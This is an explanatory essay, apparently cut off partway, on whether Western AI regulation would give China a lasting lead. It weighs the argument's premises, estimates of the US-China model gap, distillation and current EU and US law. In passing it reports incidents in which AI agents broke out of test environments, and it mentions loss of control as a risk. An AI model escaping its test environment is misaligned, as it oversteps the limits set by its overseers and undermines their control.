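# Would AI regulation give China a lasting advantage over the West, and what would that mean for other countries?

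## The argument that regulation gives China the lead

Developers in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. As those systems have grown stronger, legislators in Washington, Brussels and the American states have proposed rules such as safety tests before release, accident reports, outside audits and limits on the data developers may use. Almost every such proposal meets the same objection. Critics argue that rules slow developers down and that Chinese developers work under lighter or better-designed ones, so regulation in the West will give China a lasting lead. The dispute also matters to other countries, because most of them use AI built by American or Chinese companies, and the leader will have some say over the terms on which they use it.

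American technology companies used a form of this argument well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traced it through earlier fights over competition and privacy law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former security officials signed a letter opposing antitrust bills on similar grounds, and Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations that had links to or received money from the big technology companies. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from the argument, but it doesn't make any step of the argument false.

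### The basic terms

A model is the part of an AI system that turns a question into an answer. Developers train a model by feeding it text, images and code and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so it becomes an ordinary one within about a year. Training and running a frontier model takes compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. The United States uses export controls to restrict the sale to China of the best chips and the machines that make them.

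Some developers keep their models' parameters (also called weights) secret and sell access to the models. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. A developer can also learn from a rival's secret model by distillation, which means asking the stronger model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. This transfers part of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. Open weights and distillation help developers who are behind, while a shortage of chips favors those who have them.

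### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Western rules slow AI development appreciably.
2. China's rules slow its own developers less, or even help them.
3. The time that Western developers lose lets China take the lead.
4. China's lead would last.
5. A lasting Chinese lead would be worse, for the West and for other countries, than the risks that the rules reduce.

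The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. Supporters can fairly reply that a one-in-three chance of lasting subordination to a rival would justify considerable sacrifices to avoid it.

Most people who make this argument state two or three of its premises and leave the audience to supply the rest. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*), which is a strong form of premise 1. He also told other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology meant handing over control of their information infrastructure, which is part of premise 5. He did not mention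 China by name (Voice of America 2025).

A month later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent the White House a submission that covered more steps of the argument. In it, the company's head of global affairs wrote that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing" (Lehane, 2025). He said China's advantages included its power to marshal resources quickly and the "regulatory arbitrage" that American state laws were creating. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. Lehane wanted the federal government to override state rules on the security of frontier models, and offered voluntary cooperation with federal agencies in return. Fortune (2025) read the proposals as suggesting that China would take the lead if OpenAI did not get its way.

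Lehane argued that an American state can enforce its law against an American company far more easily than against a Chinese one. He made the same argument about copyright, which he said denies American developers access to training data that Chinese developers use regardless. This handicap comes from the limits of courts' jurisdiction, so it would exist even if Beijing were strict with its own companies, although that strictness would offset some of it.

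The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla came closest to asserting the whole argument. In Khosla Ventures' *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*, he wrote that the country that leads in AI over the next two decades will control the distribution of technology, wealth and values, and that regulation could tilt the race towards China. On premise 5, he granted that AI brings serious risks but thought unchecked power in the hands of the West's adversaries "a far greater risk". He wanted much more money for safety research, but no aggressive regulation, and no treaties, because he thought nobody could verify them.

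Critics answer that a country cannot keep an advantage it gains by risking mass death, societal collapse or permanent loss of human control, because such a catastrophe would end the advantage too. They apply this argument to an American lead as much as to a Chinese one.

Premises 1 and 3 also leave unclear who "the West" is. Few frontier developers are European, so European law affects this race mostly through the American companies that sell in Europe, which Vance complained about in his speech. American federal and state law binds the leading developers at home. For premise 3 to hold, American developers must lose more time than China's present lag. That lag is short. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* put open models, many of them Chinese, only months behind the closed frontier.

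### Regulating less and regulating better

Premise 2 joins two possibilities with "or", and they call for opposite policies. The first possibility is that China wins because it regulates less. Scholars at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, warned that overly restrictive American rules could drive talent and investment elsewhere, possibly to rivals. If they are right, the West should cut its rules or refrain from writing them.

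If China wins because it regulates better, the West needs good rules of its own, and deregulation would widen the gap. China's rules might be clearer or quicker to satisfy, or might prevent accidents that turn the public against AI, so that Chinese firms and ministries adopt it sooner. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an early essay along these lines, appeared just after Beijing had released draft AI rules stricter than anything then under discussion in Washington or Brussels. It argues that America would more plausibly lose by falling into disorder through hasty use of AI while China stayed stable. But it also grants that central control tends to slow research, so it only partly supports the idea that strict rules help a country lead.

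Evidence about China can therefore count against one version of the argument without weakening the other. A demanding Chinese approval process is evidence against the first version, which credits China's light regulation, but not against the second, which credits its clever design. Proof that Chinese regulators approve everything would undermine only the second. Anyone who makes both arguments needs to choose between them, because a legislator cannot act on both.

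OpenAI has moved between the two positions. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) described the company's call for binding federal requirements. Lehane, who had also signed the 2025 submission, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that a technical lead is worth little if people and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it, and that strong safeguards support American leadership. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI still raised a narrower form of the older worry, warning that a patchwork of rules would slow American developers.

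Vance had already warned in Paris that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it serves the public or the incumbent. That suspicion is reasonable, but Lehane's proposal would bind only a handful of well-funded frontier laboratories and exempt start-ups, so it seems poorly suited to burdening small competitors. The reversal does show that a company can fear China's progress and still want mandatory rules. Premise 1 is a claim about particular rules, so those who hold it need to say which ones they mean.

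### Abiri's three assumptions

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, identified three assumptions that would have to be true for a country to gain security by giving up regulation.

- **Durable lead.** A burst of speed without regulation produces a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close or leap over.
- **Regulatory cost.** Licensing, mandatory testing and disclosure cost enough time or money to matter in the race, so removing them yields a real gain in speed.
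- **Net security benefit.** Reaching the frontier first brings more security than rapid, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. In his view AI capabilities spread within months, well-designed rules often help innovation, and racing leaves every country more exposed.

These assumptions correspond to premises 4, 1 and 5. Premises 2 and 3 have no counterpart because Abiri's reconstruction could apply to any country trying to outpace another, and he finds a narrower form of the same thinking in Beijing. If leads in AI fade within months, Western regulation cannot give China a lasting lead, nor can Western deregulation give America one.

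Abiri makes his opponents' view more extreme than it has to be. He says they believe each extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. Khosla, who calls for safety research, need not believe that, and neither do most legislators who vote against a bill. They need only think that a particular rule would improve safety too little to justify the delay. Refuting the extreme view doesn't refute this narrower one, which has to be argued case by case.

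Another legal scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, accepts premise 2 but does not claim that China's advantage would last. Abiri quotes her view that China's deliberately lenient approach may give its AI firms a "short-term competitive advantage" over European and American ones.

### What would make a lead last

An advantage is lasting if rivals cannot close the lead in the time its holder needs to turn it into enduring economic, military or political power. A six-month lead could therefore count as lasting when a ten-year lead does not, if the first takes four months to convert into power and the second takes fifteen years. This is why a fixed number of years is a poor test. Abiri himself allows that even one year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if a country could use that year to secure its infrastructure, set dominant standards or make breakthroughs in defence.

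The kind of lead also matters. A country can lead in models, if its developers have the most capable systems. It can lead in use, if its firms, public services and armed forces get more out of AI than those of other countries do, perhaps with second-best models. Or it can lead in influence abroad, if other countries build on its models, chips and standards and would find it expensive to switch. In 2025 Lehane called this third lead "winning diffusion" and feared that China would export its AI through the Belt and Road programme, its scheme for financing infrastructure overseas. The same rule can hurt one kind of lead and help another. For example, compulsory testing might delay a model by some weeks but make a hospital or a foreign ministry more willing to buy it.

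The usual reasons for expecting a lead to last, as Abiri lists them, are the enormous cost of data centres, the chip gap that export controls maintain, and the expense to customers of switching platforms. All three currently favour American companies, which puts premises 3 and 4 in tension. Strong barriers would make it hard for China to get ahead, but if they are weak enough for China to overtake, a Western country that had fallen behind could presumably catch up too.

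Supporters can answer this difficulty if a rule slows the pace of progress. A rule that delays each release by six months keeps developers six months behind where they would have been, however long the race lasts, but one that slows progress by a tenth leaves them six months behind after five years and a year behind after ten. A permanent difference in speed could therefore produce a lasting lead even without any barrier to imitation. But legislators can repeal a rule when they see the gap growing, so supporters also have to explain why legislators wouldn't, or why repeal would come too late.

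The American nuclear monopoly is a hard test of the definition. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years no other country had the weapon, a clearer lead than any AI developer has had. Yet the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in 1948. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet move further west, though historians still argue about how much. American power outlasted the monopoly, but it also rested on a huge economy and on alliances. By this definition the monopoly was not a durable advantage, because it ended before the United States had turned it into lasting control over Soviet behaviour.

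The time needed to convert the lead into power was partly a matter of choice. Some contemporaries, including Bertrand Russell, wanted the West to threaten war to impose international control while the monopoly lasted, and a government willing to do that might have needed less than four years. AI also differs from the bomb in that a strong enough system might speed up both further AI research and the conversion of a lead into power.

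The Hoover scholars cite a precedent that points the other way. They write that nineteenth-century China resisted railways and factories for fear of upheaval, and within decades was losing wars and territory to countries that had built them. This account is simplified, since rebellion at home also weakened the Qing state, but the industrial powers' lead does pass the test. Locomotives were no secret and China could have bought them, but it fell behind in using them and took generations to catch up.

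## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and why the gap stays small

Whether regulation could make American developers lose their lead depends on how far China trails now. Estimates from 2026 range from six weeks to nine months, and even estimates for a single model can differ by half a year. Other estimates are percentages, which are even harder to compare. Much of the disagreement arises because people use different tests and convert scores into time in different ways.

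### From a score to a delay

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, ran it on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers) in cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

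A plain average of the nine results would mislead, because climbing from 90 to 95 per cent on one benchmark may take more ability than climbing from 40 to 60 on another. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

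p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, and CAISI set the scale so that 200 extra points triple the odds.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 13. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time, and about 59 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it 10 per cent of the time. To convert this gap into months, CAISI plotted the scores of earlier American models against their release dates and looked for when the best of them had scored about the same as V4 Pro. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

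The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it can be much longer. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, had a backward-looking gap of about five months. But scaling01 expected Chinese developers to take until March 2027 to match Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic launched eleven months earlier, in April 2026. Nearly everyone quotes the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one is a forecast and so less certain.

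DeepSeek's own tests gave a more flattering picture of V4 Pro, putting it about level with American models only two months old on the benchmarks the company chose to report. But DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that it lagged by roughly three to six months, as Chris McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

### The dispute over private tests

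Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks are not public. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, an independent non-profit. V4 Pro scored 44 and 46 per cent on these two, against 78 and 79 for GPT-5.5. On three public mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally, so the two private benchmarks account for about three tenths of the result on these nine.

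Some developers objected to this. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reported a popular online thread that called the evaluation a "hit piece" and criticized the choice of held-out tests. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench's tasks, so they cannot tell whether the tasks favor American models or the scoring is fair. CAISI also belongs to the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls against China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said the centre probably has a political agenda. It contrasted CAISI's finding of a widening gap with the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

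Evaluators keep some tests private because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and then score well without being able to do unfamiliar work. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also hosted V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on one public benchmark, so a faulty set-up is unlikely. The gap on the ARC puzzles, which CAISI did not write, is about as large as the gap on PortBench.

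Outside evidence also favours private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a host that serves a degraded version exaggerates the gap. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting the model itself. Its figure of eight months is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work than DeepSeek's figure of two, but a user whose work resembles the public benchmarks may notice a much smaller difference.

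### The measurements side by side

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, put the gap at 2.7 per cent and, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), described it as "effectively closed". Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a similar gap in October using LiveBench, a public ranking. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a difference of 3 per cent. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

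Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap in months. Like CAISI, it combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The best Chinese models are mostly open, so this lag closely approximates the gap between China and the United States, though the comparison includes open models from any country.

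*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at hacking. It compared V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

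By late November, estimates of the lag had grown. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it was up to nine months. It also cited an Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September.

| Source | Date (2026) | Comparison and method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | Annual edition | Benchmark scores of American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
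| CAISI | May | V4 Pro; nine benchmarks on an ability scale | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open against best closed models; ability scale | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro; cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3; Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3; preliminary score on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
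| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October | V4.1 Flash against Anthropic's best; LiveBench | 3% |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | Autumn | GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Late November | Press estimate, if distillation becomes harder | Up to 9 months |

### Why 3 per cent and eight months can both be true

A test that strong models nearly max out hides differences in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 13 times V4 Pro's. On a hard task that V4 Pro solves 50 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time, a gap of 43 points. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach about 99.6 per cent, a gap of less than five points. This is why the mathematics results alone make it look as if V4 Pro has caught up.

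LiveBench scores in the low eighties leave some room for improvement, so this can't be the whole explanation. Converting a gap in scores into months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving on that test. The 2.3-point gap between 81.1 and 83.4 is about seven months of progress if the top score rises by a third of a point a month, but about five weeks if it rises by two points a month.

A model can also be only a few months behind but trail by a sizeable margin in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which matched an American model just 3.4 months older. The best American model had reached 60 by then, so GLM-5.2 was 15 per cent behind. The gap was this large because the American frontier had jumped in those few months.

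The measured gap also depends on the mix of tasks in each index. Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index but four to five months behind on Epoch's. Its strengths are coding and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. By scaling01's count, these make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old American model.

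Months are the better unit for the argument about regulation, because a rule delays a developer. But models now improve more in a month than they used to, so the same lag means a larger gap in ability. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a follower six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can. If the length doubled every eight months, the follower could handle tasks more than half as long.

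### From DeepSeek R1 to late 2026

DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model, startled investors in January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had introduced the approach four months earlier with o1-preview, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* points out that R1 still did not fully catch up with o1-preview.

Chinese models improved a great deal over the rest of that year, but so did American ones, and the gap did not close. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind on cyber tasks. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. The model solved 56 per cent of the tasks on a standard software benchmark, against 25 per cent for the original R1 ten months earlier. But it did worse on multi-step software and cyber tasks than GPT-5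 and the even older Claude Opus 4.

The lag shrank in the first half of 2026. CAISI had found that V4 Pro trailed American models by eight months, but it judged Z.ai's June release, GLM-5.2, to be level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's cyber skills level with those of a four-month-old American model, although GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench. These results weaken the suspicion that CAISI's methods always make China appear to be falling further behind.

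Kimi K3 followed in July, and commentators compared it to R1. It reached third place on the Artificial Analysis index and first place on the coding leaderboard of Arena, a popular ranking site. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation. He was directly making the argument described in the previous section, based on one model's place on a few rankings.

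Broader tests gave less dramatic results. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and more likely six, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It did not reach the most serious level of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, but the best American models did on about 20.

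By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence still announced its record-low gap three weeks later. In late November, Tom's Hardware found that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 per cent less. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which may explain part of the difference.

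Timing also makes the gap look more volatile than it is. A backward-looking lag is shortest when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. If no Chinese developer had improved on Kimi K3, its lag would have grown from about five months in July to more than nine by the end of November, even without any slowdown in Chinese research. Headlines tend to follow big releases, when the gap is narrowest.

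The gap probably narrowed from late 2025 to July 2026 and has widened somewhat since, though neither change is large by past standards. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, never by less than four or more than 14. Every model at the top of Epoch's index in that period was American. The lead has often passed from one American company to another, and no model since GPT-4 has held it for much more than three months.

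Release dates may also understate the American lead. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and scaling01 thinks the true gap could be about a month longer because American companies spend more time on safety testing. A law that lengthened this testing would make China look closer on public rankings without necessarily slowing American companies' research.

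### Why followers stay close

When an American developer makes a discovery, others soon know roughly what it found. Releasing a product shows competitors that something is possible. Once OpenAI had shown that models answer better if they reason at length, its competitors knew that this line of research was worth funding. Researchers in both countries also publish many of the details, so each side learns from the other. When a developer publishes a model's weights, competitors can study the model directly and build on it.

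Catching up also takes less processing power than leading. Training methods improve every year, so the processing power needed to reach a given level keeps falling. If it fell by two-thirds in a year, a developer six months behind would need only about 58 per cent of what the leader used to reach the same level. The follower also skips many of the leader's failed experiments. These savings matter a good deal to Chinese companies, which are short of advanced chips.

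Chinese developers have added methods of their own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but splits much of the work among 896 specialised parts and activates only 16 of them for any request. Its developer, Moonshot, says that its new designs make it about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation at turning extra computing and data into ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credited the talent of Moonshot's small team with making up for much of its shortage of chips.

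People carry knowledge with them too. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh before he started the company in Beijing. Some transfers are criminal. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese businesses. Stealing a frontier model's weights would help far more, closing the gap overnight. But the thief would have only that model, so the gap would reopen when the victim released its next one.

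China also has many developers whose models are close to the country's best. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese competitors that take turns in the lead. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have each had the leading Chinese model at some point since the start of 2025, so a failure at one of them, or American sanctions against it, would not set China back much.

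### Distillation and its limits

American officials emphasize distillation most. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted capabilities from American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024, in breach of the owners' terms and probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They acknowledged that distillation itself is a legitimate technique, which many developers use on their own models.

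Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. The public evidence doesn't settle how much it contributes. Developers use distilled text mainly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good material can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Distillation could therefore matter even though the agencies counted only billions of tokens (fragments of words) of extracted text, while DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on about 15 trillion.

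Researchers who looked at Kimi K3 doubted that copying was the main reason for its performance. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thought that distillation from Anthropic's models had clearly helped but came nowhere near explaining all of the model's performance. Both were judging from outside the company that made Kimi K3, although Bakker works for a competitor that would have had a motive to blame copying.

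The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised the possibility that distillation explains the model's weakness at breaking into software. American developers block many answers about serious attacks, so a competitor that trains on their models' answers has few such answers to learn from. This is plausible, but it fits GLM-5.2 badly, because CAISI found that model closer to the American frontier in cyber skills than overall. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, may have put its effort elsewhere.

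American developers have made copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copiers. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reported that the agencies urged companies to get better at spotting suspicious use and to share what they learn. The defences are reportedly hindering DeepSeek. But the United States tightened Chinese access to rented chips at about the same time, so it is too early to say how much of the wider gap in November came from the new defences.

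Suppose Chinese and American developers now advance at the same speed, and a quarter of Chinese progress depends on copying American models. If copying stopped completely and nothing replaced it, the gap would grow by three months a year. If half of Chinese progress depended on copying, the gap would grow by six months a year, and a seven-month lag would become 19 months after two years. In practice, some copying would continue and developers would put more work into other methods, so these figures are upper limits under each assumption.

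### Following and overtaking

A developer that copies a stronger model can overtake it only by also doing its own research, because copying teaches it only what that model already does. It might use the stronger model's answers to get started, then improve by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check whether the result works. There are precedents in other industries, including high-speed rail. Chinese train makers licensed designs from Siemens, Kawasaki and others in the 2000s, and China now has the world's largest high-speed network, with trains of its own design.

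Extrapolating from past trends doesn't clearly show whether or when Chinese AI models will overtake American ones. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 if the trends of July 2026 continued. On Epoch's index, the trend lines never crossed. The results differ because the indexes use different tests, and developments since July have counted against the 2027 forecast.

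Supporters of the regulation argument expect China to overtake the United States if American developers slow down. But a slowdown would also slow China, to the extent that it relies on copying new American models and ideas. If a quarter of Chinese progress came from copying, each month that American developers lost would narrow the gap by only about three weeks, and they would have to lose more than nine months to give up a seven-month lead. If half came from copying, they would have to lose 14 months. If the delay affected only public releases, Chinese researchers could still learn from papers and departing staff, but American companies would keep their internal lead. So if the security agencies are right that copying is the core of China's strategy, there is less reason to fear that a modest American delay would hand China the lead.

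If China overtook the United States, it would lose the advantages of following. Its developers would have to pay for their own failed experiments, and American companies could study Chinese models. As long as Chinese developers kept publishing their weights, this would be easier than studying closed American models is for Chinese companies today. Chinese developers could stop publishing once they had a lead to protect, but for now competitors can build on their work. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, has already built its own coding model on top of a Chinese one, according to The Decoder.

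## Whether regulation slows AI development in the West

American developers have been seven months ahead of Chinese developers on average, so regulation would have to delay them by at least that long to give China the lead. Opponents of AI rules seldom say how much delay they expect from a rule, but for some rules it can be roughly estimated.

A rule can slow development in four ways. Compliance uses up developers' money, staff time and computing power. Release is delayed while a finished model waits for tests or approval. Legal uncertainty makes developers hold back because they don't know what the law requires now or will require next year. And some firms never start because founders or investors expect the rules to make the business unprofitable.

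A rich laboratory can easily pay for compliance, and it can train its next model while a finished one waits for approval. Start-ups find both harder. The number of firms that regulation prevents from starting is the hardest effect to measure. These firms leave no accounts to examine, so researchers can only estimate how many there would have been without the rule.

### What the law requires now

Most frontier developers are American, but the strictest law is the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including biological weapons, cyber attacks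 and loss of control.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with $40 billion in annual sales could face a fine of $1.2 billion.

American developers have no comparable federal statute to obey, only state laws and proposals for a national one.

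| Law | What it asks of frontier developers | Status in early December 2026 | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; risk management for the most advanced models | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
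| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reports | Not law | $1 million per violation per day in an earlier draft |

California has also taken up SB 813, and Illinois has taken up SB 315. The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

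The American rules mostly don't apply to small companies. SB 53's strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, which takes a very large data centre.

So far, European enforcement has consisted of requests for information. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training material. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents,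 according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Answering such requests takes lawyers' and engineers' time but does not stop a company from training or selling a model.

Europe also postponed the part of its law that affects the most businesses. Amendments known as the Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those rules mainly burden companies that build or use applications, so the delay gives frontier developers little relief.

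### The cost of not knowing the law

In the United States, companies worry as much about the number of AI laws as about their content. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that David Sacks of the White House said 50 different state regimes threatened to "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Few of those laws govern how companies build frontier models.

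The same group estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depended on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is weak evidence about the cost of state laws, and it concerns the use of AI more than its development.

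At a debate in December, the group's president, Matt Schruers, gave the more concrete example of states that require online services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information the services may collect or keep to do so. He warned that such conflicts weigh most on small businesses, which may withdraw from some states altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier laboratories are less affected because they can hire lawyers for all 50 states.

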